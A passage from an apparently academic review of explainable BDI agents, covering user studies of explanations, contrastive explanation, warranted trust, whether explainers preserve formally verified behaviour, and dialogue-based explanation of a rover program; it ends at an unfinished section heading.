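Experiments on BDI agents have mostly measured how people react to explanations, not whether they can predict what an agent will do. Suppose a visitor asks the coffee agent why it fetched its own card and receives all six factors, each of them accurate. She may like the explanation, feel that she understands the agent, and trust it more, but still be unable to say where it will get its coffee tomorrow.

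### One or two reasons at a time

*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues) reports three studies of explanations given by the kind of simulated character that Harbers built for virtual training.

| Participants | Exercise | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 navy instructors | A fire on a ship | Explained 12 actions in their own words, then chose the most useful of four explanations for each |
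| 20 people new to firefighting | A house fire | Chose the most useful of four explanations for 16 actions |
| 30 people who could make pancakes | Cooking | Explained 11 actions, rated one kind of explanation for each, then marked the goals and beliefs they would use |

Of the instructors' 88 explanations, 62 contained one item and 26 contained two. Harbers and colleagues could classify every item as a belief or a goal. The cooks marked an average of 1.7 items per action. People who explain such actions themselves therefore offer far fewer than six factors.

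What people wanted in an explanation depended partly on the action's place in the goal tree. When a character had picked one of several options, the firefighting novices chose the belief behind the action 85 per cent of the time. For a step in a fixed sequence, they most often chose the goal directly above it, at 43 per cent. The coffee agent example might show why. "I wanted a staff card" would explain borrowing a colleague's card just as well as fetching its own, so a listener who wonders why the agent fetched its own card needs to know that it had one.

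The instructors and cooks leaned more towards goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices find beliefs more informative because beliefs are harder to work out from the situation. But the studies also differed in subject and method, so familiarity with the task may not be the reason.

Each group of ten cooks rated only one kind of explanation: the goal above the action, the belief that enabled it, or what the character would do next. Even the best kind for each type of action scored only 3.4, 3.0 or 2.9 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper describes these scores as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of that scale is 3. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, their own paper on the cooking study, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues conclude that every action seems to need at least one item besides the goal directly above it. The guidelines therefore recommend giving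 that goal and the enabling belief together.

All three studies measured which explanations people thought useful. None tested whether trainees learned more from an exercise when the characters explained themselves.

### A teammate that gives its reasons

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) measured performance in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. Sixteen people each worked with a BDI agent to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver six of them in a given order, as fast as they could. The partners could not see each other, and only one of them could be in a room at a time, so they had to coordinate by sending messages.

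Each person did the task twice. In one session the agent reported what it saw and what it was doing, such as going to Room B3. In the other it also gave its goal, such as searching there for an orange block. Half the participants started with each version, so that practice would not favour either.

The teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without. But people rated how well they understood what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without, a statistically significant difference. Ten of the sixteen thought the agent gave too little information when it didn't explain itself, and only one thought so when it did. Their rating of how well they understood the reasons for its behaviour rose only from 5.7 to 5.9, even though the explanations gave those reasons.

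Harbers and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the explanations did not save time. Reading the longer messages took time. People could usually infer the agent's goal from its actions, and several correctly assumed from the start that it would cooperate. The researchers suggest trying an agent that is colour-blind or cannot process certain messages, since people would then have something to find out. The study was also small. Completion times varied by about 100 seconds from person to person, so a study of sixteen people could easily miss a saving of half a minute.

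The paper also reports that people were poor judges of their team's performance, because their ratings correlated negatively with actual performance (−0.55 for the team's performance in the sessions with explanations). This may be a misreading, because the study measured performance by completion time and the paper does not mention reversing the times so that higher meant better. If the times were not reversed, the negative correlation means that people correctly gave faster teams higher ratings.

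### Why the bus was better

The virtual-training studies offered people beliefs and goals but no valuings. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, included them. They asked people to imagine that SAM, an assistant on their phone, had just bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. SAM could explain this with four kinds of item:

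- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was;
- a valuing: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user;
- a desire: SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus;
- a link: to make that possible, it needed to buy a ticket.

Participants ranked five explanations made from these items. They ranked the beliefs and the valuing together highest. The valuing alone and the explanation with all four kinds of item came next, with no significant difference between them. The beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire came last.

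A statistical model of the rankings estimated that including the valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, which would raise an even chance to about 92 per cent. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while the link cut them by about two-thirds. But only the longest explanation contained the link, so people may have disliked the explanation's length rather than the link.

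Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-item explanations, which are common in earlier work, are too short. The ranking partly supports this, because people preferred the valuing with the beliefs to the valuing alone. But they also preferred the valuing alone to the two beliefs, so the kind of item seems to matter more than the number of items.

SAM's valuing gave speed as the reason for the choice. Winikoff's basic explainer would report only a bare preference for the bus over walking, which the survey did not test. The result therefore supports labelling an agent's options with attributes such as cost and distance, but provides little evidence about bare preferences.

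### Asking "instead of what?"

People who ask why somebody did something often have an alternative in mind. Winikoff uses that alternative, the foil, to shorten the answer. His explainer treats a question of the form "why did you do X instead of F?" as a filter on the full explanation:

1. Find the lowest node in the goal-plan tree that is above both X and F. This is the choice that separated them.
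2. Drop the goals and conditions at or above that node, because they apply to F as well.
3. Drop the failed conditions and preferences that belong to choices higher up the tree. Keep those at the node itself and below it.
4. Keep the preconditions of X but drop those of earlier actions. Winikoff assumes that somebody who asks about X found the earlier steps unsurprising.

Take the kitchen run again, and ask "why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" The lowest node above both actions is "get a staff card". Two of the six factors survive:

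| Factor in the full explanation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | A colleague's card would have served the same goal |
| It believed it had its own card | Kept | Only this option requires it |
| It believed a staff card was available | Dropped | Kitchen coffee requires this whichever card the agent uses |
| It believed Ann was not in her office | Dropped | This concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
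| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | This is the choice the question is about |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | This also concerns where to get coffee |

The filter is less exact when a choice has more than two options, because the rules keep every alternative at the node where X and F separate. Suppose the agent goes to the shop while Ann is out and a staff card is available, and someone asks why it went there instead of to Ann's office. The answer includes Ann's absence, but also a preference for the shop over the kitchen, which the person didn't ask about.

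If the questioner does not name a foil, the explainer finds the actions that could have replaced X, computes the answer for each, and combines the answers. For "why did you fetch your own card?", one possible foil is going to the shop. That contrast involves both of the agent's choices, so the answer again includes all six factors, and the visitor gets a short answer only if she asks a specific question.

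To test how much the filter shortens explanations in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches at each goal, figures he based on the pancake agent's tree. For every action in every tree, a program compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive answer for each valid foil. The typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full explanation exceeded ten factors, so the filter removed more from longer explanations. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full explanations in trees that other researchers had written for a lift controller and a logistics program.

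The test counted factors, so it could not show whether people would miss the ones that the filter removed.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff studied that question with people recruited online. A third of them received full explanations, a third received contrastive ones and a third received none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a drone that assists in search and rescue. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did, followed by the explanation, if any.

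Of the 161 people who responded, 12 failed both of the survey's attention checks and 18 failed one. The checks asked whether people agreed with plainly false statements, such as that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Winikoff excluded these 30 people and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104, or about 35 in each group.

After each scenario, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the decision. After each system's third scenario, participants answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

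| Scenario | Items in full explanation | Items in contrastive answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Drone heads for a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | 7 | 3 | No significant preference |
| Drone heads for the depot | 7 | 2 | No significant preference |

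The two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation show how the filter can remove information they want. In the pancake scenario, the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive answer was that the robot had a spatula. Winikoff points out that people who did not have tossing in mind may have wanted to be told that the first side was ready. In the drone scenario, the contrastive answer was that the drone was not at the charging station. This explains why it flew there instead of charging on the spot, but omits the obvious reason for going, its low battery.

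Earlier studies had also found that results varied by scenario. Winikoff mentions one from 2017 by Frank Kaptein and colleagues, which compared goal-based and belief-based explanations given by a robot to children and adults.

On trust, contrastive answers did better than full explanations for both systems. These are the median scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
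|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The column for full explanations has two values because the paper gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and the reverse in the next. Either way, contrastive answers score between a third and two-thirds of a point higher, and the difference is statistically significant for both systems.

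Trust did not differ significantly between either kind of explanation and no explanation. Winikoff nevertheless states in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. The medians are consistent with this claim, but his test does not support it.

His evidence is better on whether people believed the system had acted correctly. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less likely to believe this than people who received no explanation. Contrastive answers made no significant difference compared with no explanation, but they did better than full explanations in the first two pancake scenarios.

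How well people felt they understood differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation in only one of the six scenarios, mixing by hand, and ratings of quality and detail did not differ significantly in any. Six independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive, so the single result on understanding may be due to chance. The two results against full explanations are somewhat stronger, with p values of 0.010 and 0.012, but both narrowly miss the threshold of 0.008 that a simple correction for six scenarios would set.

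The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that explanations have no effect. With about 35 people per group, such an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

A flaw in the materials may have made the full explanations of the drone look worse. In its last two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations included a confusing sentence about a task to guide the first responder, which the contrastive answers left out. Participants answered the longer questions about trust in the drone right after those scenarios, so that sentence may explain part of the gap in trust.

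### Trust and warranted trust

Winikoff counts higher trust as a benefit because the systems in his scenarios behaved well. But if the coffee agent has a faulty sensor and is about to take Ann's pods while she is out, a good explanation should make people trust it less. To tell whether explanations lead people to trust an agent only when it deserves it, researchers need cases in which the agent is wrong.

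Suppose people review the agent's decisions and can accept or overrule each one, and half the decisions are wrong. The figures below are invented:

| | Sound decisions accepted | Faulty decisions accepted | All decisions accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Explainer A | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Explainer B | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | 77.5% |

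In an experiment that used only sound decisions, explainer A would look best and explainer B worst. When faulty decisions are included, explainer B is clearly more useful, even though people accept less than half of what the agent does.

Winikoff supports his result by citing a 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues, which is open to the same uncertainty. The study evaluated explanations in a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes and found that people who received them were less likely to follow the system's recommendations. Kaptein's group speculated that this was because the explanations contained things people already knew. Whether the effect was harmful depends on how good the recommendations were.

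Ratings of an agent can also reflect the rater's own performance. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people rated an agent after working with it on a task, and those who had done better tended to rate it as more benevolent, all else being equal. If an explanation happens to accompany an easy task, people may give the agent credit for their own success.

The four main experiments differ in what they measured:

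| Experiment | Preference | Trust | Felt understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues, virtual training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harbers and colleagues, teamwork | Only the amount of information | No | Yes | No, but they measured team speed |
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Yes | One question, with no comparison group | Only of the explanation itself | No |
| Winikoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

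To measure trust, Winikoff asked people whether the system's actions were very predictable, but did not ask them to predict any. The closest thing to an objective test of contrastive explanations comes from work on self-driving cars. According to Winikoff, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues found in 2021 that people who received contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

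### An experiment with faulty agents

Researchers could test whether explanations help by building several versions of the coffee agent and planting faults in half of them. One faulty version might still believe that Ann is in after she has left. Another might ignore a colleague's offer of a card, and a third might go to the shop first because somebody listed the plans in the wrong order. Each participant would watch one version make several trips, without knowing whether it had a fault.

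Chance would decide what each participant received:

- no explanation;
- the full explanation of each trip;
- contrastive answers to questions that the participant chose;
- the full explanation with the programmer's reasons for the order of the plans;
- a text as long as the full explanation, made up of true facts that had no bearing on the trip.

The irrelevant text would show how much of any effect comes from having more to read. The programmer's reasons would test the view that people need knowledge the program does not contain.

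Participants would then see new situations and predict where the agent would go before finding out. They would also decide whether to take over or let it continue, and earn a small payment for each correct prediction and decision. They would rate their trust, their understanding and the explanations only after these tasks. Researchers could see whether people who felt they understood the agent had predicted its behaviour more accurately.

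An explainer would pass if its users predicted the agent more accurately and stopped more of the faulty trips without stopping many more of the sound ones. It would fail if it raised trust in sound and faulty agents alike, even if people liked its answers.

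## Whether an explainer leaves the verified behaviour unchanged

An explainer is extra software, and someone may already have verified the agent without it. A proof covers only the program that the checker searched, so engineers who add an explainer must either verify the agent again or show that the change does not affect the properties already proved.

### One set of beliefs for both purposes

There are good reasons to expect self-explanation and formal verification to be compatible, since explanations and AJPF's properties can refer to the same beliefs, goals and actions. To check that the agent pays at the shop only when it believes it has money, AJPF looks up `haveMoney` among the agent's beliefs. An explainer that answers "why did you pay?" cites the same belief. The trip that someone asks about is also one path through the graph that AJPF searched, as long as the agent received only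 percepts that the model allowed.

Explanations can therefore help engineers check a proof. If the payment property holds in every run, no accurate explanation can show that the agent paid without believing it had money. If such an explanation appears, the log is wrong, the agent is running a different program, or something happened that the model left out. An explainer could also help when a proof fails, because a counterexample is a run that it can explain. An engineer could ask why the agent paid after losing its wallet, and see that the agent last checked for money before it set off.

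But two programs can use the same beliefs and goals and still behave differently. The risk depends largely on where engineers put the explainer.

### Three places to put it

One option is to make explanation part of the agent's own reasoning. A programmer who follows a pattern like TriQPAN, which ends each decision by notifying the explainer, might change the plan for paying to this:

```
+!payAtShop : haveMoney <- notify(paying); pay(shop).
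```

The earlier proof about paying relied on the assumption that percepts change only when the agent acts. If the checker's model counts the notification as an action, the wallet can disappear between the test and the payment, and the agent can then pay without believing it has money. The proof therefore fails, even though the notification only sends a message. If the model does not count the notification as an action, the proof still holds, but the notification lengthens the real gap between the test and the payment.

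Alternatively, the interpreter can keep the log. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, added a logger to the interpreter for Gwendolen, the language AJPF checks. They put the logging commands in the code for the transition rules, which define what an agent can do next from any state, so programmers do not have to edit their plans. When the agent selects a plan, for instance, the interpreter records the plan and the intention it belongs to.

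A logger in the interpreter can record changes that are not written in the agent program. In GOAL, for example, the interpreter automatically deletes a goal once the agent has achieved it. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) gives this as a reason for building the logger into the interpreter instead of adding logging commands to the agent program.

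The third design puts the explainer in a separate program. In Winikoff and colleagues' proposed architecture for AgentSpeaX, the agent first sends the explainer its plans and any information it has about the preconditions and effects of its actions. As it runs, the agent reports each action and goal, together with its beliefs at the time. The explainer stores these reports and computes the answers. Winikoff and colleagues claim that this separation preserves the agent's semantics, meaning the rules for how it runs.

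This design keeps the work of composing answers out of the agent. But either extra steps in the plans or the interpreter must still supply the reports, so the design has the same risks as whichever one it uses. The agent must also never wait for the explainer. If the explainer crashed and the agent paused until it could deliver its next report, the agent might never reach the shop.

### What engineers have to prove

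An explainer need not leave the agent's runs exactly as they were. It is enough to prove the following about every run of the extended agent:

1. Take the run and delete the explanation data from each state. This includes the log, any questions and answers, and anything else that exists only for the explainer.
2. Merge neighbouring states that are now identical.
3. The result must match a run of the verified agent after the same merging.

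For example, a verified agent might go through these states at the shop:

> at the till with money → has paid → has coffee

The extended agent might write to its log before paying and answer a question afterwards:

> at the till with money → at the till with money → has paid → has paid → has coffee

Merging the repeated states gives the first run again.

This is enough to preserve any "always" or "eventually" property that does not mention the explanation data. The extended run contains the same states as the verified run, with some repeated. Anything true in every state of the verified run is therefore true in every state of the extended run, and if the verified run eventually reaches a state where the agent has coffee, so does the extended run. The argument also covers combinations such as "always, if the agent has paid, it eventually has coffee", because from any point in the extended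 run, the rest of that run matches the rest of the verified run from the corresponding point, apart from repeats.

However, the repeats have to end. If an agent stood at the till answering questions forever, merging the repeats would leave a run that stops at the till. The verified agent has no such run, so the proof would correctly fail.

A property that uses "next" can be true of the verified agent and false of the extended one. For example, "In the next state after standing at the till with money, the agent has paid" is true of the first run above and false of the second. AJPF's property language has no "next" operator, so properties written in it do not have this problem. But *Two-stage agent program verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) extended AJPF to export its models to two other checkers, SPIN and PRISM, partly to use richer property languages. Engineers who use those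 languages need to re-examine each property for the extended agent.

Properties with deadlines always need to be checked again. The limit in "the agent pays within three steps" includes the repeats that the merging removes, and whether "the agent pays within two seconds" holds depends on how long each step takes.

The argument shows that the extended agent does nothing new, but not that it can still do everything it could before. CAN-verify, for example, can report that a task *sometimes* succeeds. An agent that could choose between the kitchen and the shop might always choose the kitchen once it had an explainer. Each of its runs would still be a run of the verified agent, but it would no longer sometimes go to the shop.

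Engineers can prove all this by going through the interpreter's rules instead of examining runs one at a time. They show that each step of the extended agent either does what a step of the verified agent would do or changes only explanation data. They also show that the agent cannot go on changing only explanation data for ever. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues provide a useful starting point. They write out a simplified version of Gwendolen's rules and label each one with the events it logs, without changing which state follows which. They do not state or prove that the logged agent behaves like the original.

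### Questions in the agent's inbox

AgentSpeaX lets agents question one another through two new types of message. An AskWhy message names an action, a time and optionally a foil, and a TellWhy message returns the explanatory factors. Winikoff and colleagues claim that these messages require no structural change to the reasoning cycle, add no components to the agent's state and do not affect the execution of existing constructs.

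The claim about existing constructs is right in a narrow sense, because the rules for ordinary steps stay the same and an agent that never sends or receives the new messages behaves as it did before. The claim about the agent's state is less accurate. The paper defines five parts to the temporary information an AgentSpeak agent keeps during each cycle, such as the plan under consideration, but when a TellWhy message arrives, the explanation is added as a sixth part.

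An agent's runs can change even if none of its existing rules do. Sending an AskWhy message suspends the intention that sent it until a reply arrives. Suppose the coffee agent finds the pod cupboard locked, and its plan is to ask Ann's software assistant why it locked the cupboard. The agent stops fetching coffee while it waits for the reply, although it can carry on with other intentions. The rules set no time limit, so if the assistant has crashed, the agent may never get its coffee. A proof about the old plan does not cover the plan that includes this question, so the programmer would have to repeat the verification for the new plan.

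Receiving questions is a subtler problem because it can affect an agent even when its plans are unchanged. Winikoff and colleagues describe an agent as processing one message in each reasoning cycle, but their rule for AskWhy leaves the agent at the message-processing step after it answers, so it can answer another waiting question before turning to its plans. If questions arrived faster than the agent could answer them, it might never get to its plans. This would break "eventually" properties, though "always" properties would still hold.

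A limit of one message per cycle would fix that, but questions could still delay other messages. If the agent answers a visitor before it reads a message saying that Ann has left, it may set off for her office. The original proof covers this behaviour if the checker considered runs in which messages arrive late, but otherwise it may not.

For an agent that only answers questions, then, the claim that verified behaviour stays the same is reasonable under these conditions:

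- the agent answers a limited number of questions between ordinary steps;
- none of its decisions depends on the log or on an explanation;
- the verified model allowed other messages to arrive late;
- no requirement uses "next" or a deadline.

Winikoff and colleagues suggest that an agent might reason over an explanation it receives and use it to decide what to do next, which would break the second condition. If Ann's assistant replied that it had locked the cupboard because the pods had run out, a sensible coffee agent would stop going there. The explanation would then be an input like any other, and engineers would have to include it in the model they check.

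The separate explainer has a similar but smaller effect. It returns its answer to the agent in an ordinary Tell message, which updates the agent's beliefs. In AgentSpeak a new belief is an event, and the agent may have a plan that responds to it. Engineers could avoid this by having the explainer reply directly to whoever asked.

### How a log defeats the checker

A model checker saves work by exploring each state only once, however many routes lead to it. But if the state includes a log of how the agent got there, every route leads to a different state.

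Suppose that each step can end in one of three ways, such as success, failure or delay, and that the log records which. There are three possible logs after one step, nine after two and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten. Counting the empty log and all the shorter ones, the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573

Adding the log to an agent that might otherwise have only five states gives the checker at least 88,573 to explore after ten steps, and that number roughly triples with each further step.

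The log also interferes with proofs of "eventually" properties. To show that the agent might never get coffee, the checker looks for a loop in which the agent never gets any. If the log grows at every step, no state ever recurs, so the checker finds no loop and keeps searching until the computer runs out of memory. If the agent is walking back and forth between two locked doors, an engineer who stops the search after ten steps could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

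One remedy is to keep only the ten most recent log entries. This makes the number of states finite and restores the loops, but each state of the agent could still occur with up to 88,573 versions of the log.

It is better to leave the log out when the checker compares states. The coffee agent then has five states again, whatever its log contains. Leaving the log out is sound if any two states that differ only in their logs satisfy the same parts of the requirement and allow the same next steps, apart from what the agent writes in the log. A log that the agent writes to but never reads usually meets these conditions.

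Programmers might break this condition because the log contains useful information. For example, the requirement about money lets the agent keep buying coffee all day. A programmer could prevent that by allowing the shop plan only when the log contains no purchase from today. The agent's decisions would then depend on the log, but a checker that ignores the log would treat the agent before and after its first coffee as being in the same state. It would explore the state before the coffee, skip the one after, and might never examine what the agent does when the shop plan is unavailable. The programmer should instead record the purchase as an ordinary belief, so that the checker takes it into account.

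Leaving the log out of the comparison between states may not be enough, because loggers can add data elsewhere in the state. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues gave each intention an identity number so that an explainer can follow it through the log. If each new intention to fetch coffee gets a new number, two otherwise identical states will differ. Engineers need to leave these numbers out of the comparison too, and make sure the interpreter never uses them to choose between intentions.

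The Gwendolen logger records events only when someone enables it, so developers could avoid the problem by switching it off during verification. The checker would then search a different configuration from the one that runs in the building, and the developers would still need an argument that the two behave alike.

### What logging costs

Even a log that has no influence on the agent's decisions takes time to write. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker measured this for GOAL programs. They used four agents that played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3, and counted how many reasoning cycles the agents completed in a minute, averaged over ten runs for each kind of log:

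| What the interpreter recorded | Cycles, all four agents | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus locations in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording changes and code locations cut the number of cycles by about 10 per cent, while recording every state in full cut it by 90 per cent. Earlier tools that recorded runs of ordinary Java and Smalltalk programs slowed them by a factor of 2 to 300. Recording agent programs adds less overhead because the interpreter can log decisions and changes of belief instead of every operation the computer performs.

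What to record therefore matters more than whether to record. In the AgentSpeaX architecture, the agent sends its beliefs with every action and goal, which is closer to the resource-heavy method. Sending only the changes would give the explainer enough to work out the agent's beliefs at any time.

A 10 per cent fall in the number of cycles means that each cycle took about 11 per cent longer. An agent that used to react in 0.95 seconds might then take 1.05 seconds and miss a one-second deadline. These figures are averages from one program in one language, and meeting a deadline depends on the slowest case. A logger for a language with plans must also record changes to intentions, and Koeman, Dennis and colleagues report no measurements for theirs.

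Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker also tested whether logging changed what agents did. They took 84 single-agent programs and 42 three-agent systems that students had written to control robots in a simulated world of blocks. First they ran each one 100 times without logging to find its failures. Then they counted how many runs it took, with and without logging, for all the same failures to recur. The experiment took almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours.

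All the failures recurred with the log switched on, and no new ones appeared. The single-agent programs repeated their failures on every run. The three-agent systems needed 11 runs on average, and logging did not change that number significantly (p = 0.43).

That is good evidence that a programmer can use the log to find bugs, which was the purpose of the test, but weaker evidence that the verified behaviour stays the same. An agent can fail the same tests as before and still take different actions along the way. The researchers also ignored failures caused by timeouts because they could not reproduce them consistently, and a slower agent is most likely to produce failures of this kind. They also left out a few extreme cases that needed more than 500 runs.

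### "Why can't you go there?"

An explainer can answer questions about the past by reading a log, but the log may contain nothing about why the agent *can't* do something. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, proposes to answer such questions with a "dry run", in which the explainer makes the agent consider the action. The paper is dated October 2022, but the researchers posted it only in June 2026. It gives worked examples and leaves implementation to future work.

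Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. It takes radiation readings and has to stay a certain distance from the drums of waste. An inspector asks why it can't go to Waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The explainer then works out the answer as follows:

1. It finds the plan for going to Waypoint X and sends the agent the instruction to go there.
2. The agent tries to use the plan and finds that it cannot.
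3. The agent reports what prevented it.
4. The explainer tells the inspector that, according to the rover's map, the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rover may go.

Luckcuck and colleagues expect this to require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and the changes need care. Suppose the map shows the drum in the wrong place, which is the kind of fault an inspector asks such questions to uncover. The agent then finds it *can* use the plan, and unless something stops it, the rover sets off towards the drum.

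Explaining why an agent can't do something can also change what it does. If someone asks the coffee agent why it can't go to the shop, and the explainer gives the agent the goal of getting coffee there, the attempt fails because the agent has no money. The agent would then try its other options, and might get coffee from the kitchen.

To prevent this, the dry run has to use a copy of the agent, with several things kept apart from the original:

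- **Beliefs, goals and intentions.** The copy can change its own but not the original's.
- **Actions and messages.** None may leave the copy.
- **The log.** The explainer has to store the dry run separately, or it may later describe an imaginary trip as a real one.
- **Learned values.** An agent built on Soar or ACT-R should not update its statistics because of something it never did.
- **Computing time.** The copy must not hold up the original.

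If all of these are separate, the dry run changes only explanation data, and the earlier argument applies.

Blocking the copy's actions can prevent it from reaching later steps in a plan. The repaired shop plan, for example, tests for money again after the agent has walked to the shop. A copy that cannot walk will never reach this test unless the explainer simulates a successful walk and updates the copy's beliefs to match. To do this, the explainer needs a model of what each action does, and errors in that model can make its answer wrong.

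Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest dry runs in a simulated environment before anyone connects the agent to a robot, so no rover can drive into a drum during the test. But each dry run tests one instruction in one situation, so a refusal shows only what the agent would do given its present beliefs.

### Checking the same agent twice

Gwendolen has both a model checker and a logger, so a direct test is already possible. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues do not report using the two together to repeat a proof. Engineers could run AJPF twice on each property of the satellite agents that Dennis and colleagues verified, once with logging off and once with it on, leaving the log and the identity numbers out of the comparison of states. Both runs should give the same results. They should also produce the same number of states, because this logger adds no steps of its own.

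They should also test explainers with known faults. One might wait whenever its queue is full, another might add its answers to the agent's beliefs, and a third might actually carry out an action during a dry run. If the comparison did not detect these faults, then finding no difference with a sound explainer would be weak evidence that the explainer leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Success on a few agents would not guarantee success on others. A general result would require proving the three-part condition for the interpreter itself, using a proof assistant to go through its rules. The proof would then hold for every program in the language that met its assumptions. Requirements with deadlines would still need measurements of the slowest responses on the actual hardware, with people asking questions as fast as the system allows.

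## Whether the explanations themselves can be verified

An explainer can leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was and still give wrong answers. Engineers can test its answers on many runs, but only a proof would cover every question about every run. Three properties seem worth proving:

- An explainer is *sound* if every factor it cites contributed to the action.
- It is *complete* if it cites every factor that contributed.
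- It *terminates* if every question gets an answer after finitely many steps.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an explainer that always returns an empty list never cites anything wrongly. Completeness alone is nearly as easy, because an explainer can print the whole log. A useful explainer needs both, and completeness has to be judged against the question asked. If someone asks why the coffee agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer can leave out Ann and still be complete.

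Defining "contributed" is the hard part. One definition counts any belief the interpreter tested on the way to the action, while another counts only beliefs that would have changed the action if they had been different. If the agent would have gone to the kitchen with or without a staff card, an explainer that cites the card is sound by the first definition and unsound by the second. AgentSpeaX's designers claim soundness without choosing a definition.

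### A conversation about a rover

Dennis and Oren avoid this problem in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021) by giving explanation a different purpose. In their system, an explanation succeeds if it finds a point where the user's version of events differs from the agent's.

They prove their results for SimpleBDI, a language with only the basic features of BDI programming. This is their program for a rover that drives to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drills for a sample:

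```
take_sample_message
    -> -take_sample_message, +goal_at_location
safe_terrain, at_start, goal_at_location
    -> -at_start, +at_waypoint, do(move1)
safe_terrain, at_waypoint, goal_at_location
    -> -at_waypoint, +at_location, -goal_at_location,
       +goal_take_sample, do(move2)
at_location, goal_take_sample
    -> -goal_take_sample, do(drill)
```

Each plan has a condition before the arrow. The part after the arrow lists the beliefs the plan adds (+) or removes (-) and at most one action. Goals are ordinary beliefs with names like `goal_at_location`. The agent repeatedly perceives, selects a plan and executes it, and each stage takes one time point. It selects the first plan in the list whose condition holds, or does nothing if there isn't one.

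Two participants discuss a run of the program. Each has its own version of the run, including the plans, beliefs, percepts and actions. Each also keeps a record of what the other has asserted and denied, which is empty at the start. The rules allow these replies:

| One participant | The other can |
|---|---|
| Asks why an action did not happen | Say that it did, or ask why it should have |
| Asks why an action happened | Say that it didn't, or name the plan behind it |
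| Names a plan that the agent selected | Accept this, ask why, name a different plan, or say that it doesn't know the plan |
| Names a rival plan | Also say which of the two takes precedence |
| Asks why the agent selected a plan | State the beliefs in the plan's condition |
| States that the agent had a belief | Accept this, deny it, or ask why |
| Denies that the agent had a belief | Accept this, or ask why |
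| Asks why a belief was present or absent | Cite the percept or plan that added or removed it |

Participants can't repeat a move, and they can assert only what their own version contains.

Suppose the rover reaches the waypoint, perceives that the terrain is no longer safe, and stays where it is. The user wrongly believes that the terrain was still safe. The conversation works back from the action to its causes:

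1. **The action.** The user asks why the rover did not make its second move at time 17. The rover has no such move in its version, so it asks why the user expected one.
2. **The plan.** The user names the third plan in the program, which the rover should have selected at time 16. The rover asks why.
3. **The beliefs.** The user states the three beliefs in that plan's condition. The rover accepts that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. But the user thinks the terrain was safe from time 6 to time 16, and the rover replies that it was not safe from time 15.
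4. **The percept.** The user asks why, and the rover answers that it perceived the change at time 15.

The conversation stops there because a percept comes from outside the program. The user now knows why the rover stayed put. The conversation would have gone the same way if the sensor had been faulty and the ground safe, because it only finds where two versions differ and doesn't establish which one is true.

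In Dennis and Oren's other example, a robot in a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels when the user expected it to inspect the wall. The conversation ends when the user says that the wall plan takes precedence in the user's version of the program. This shows that the two versions order the plans differently, but not why the programmer put the barrels first.

### What the proofs about the dialogue cover

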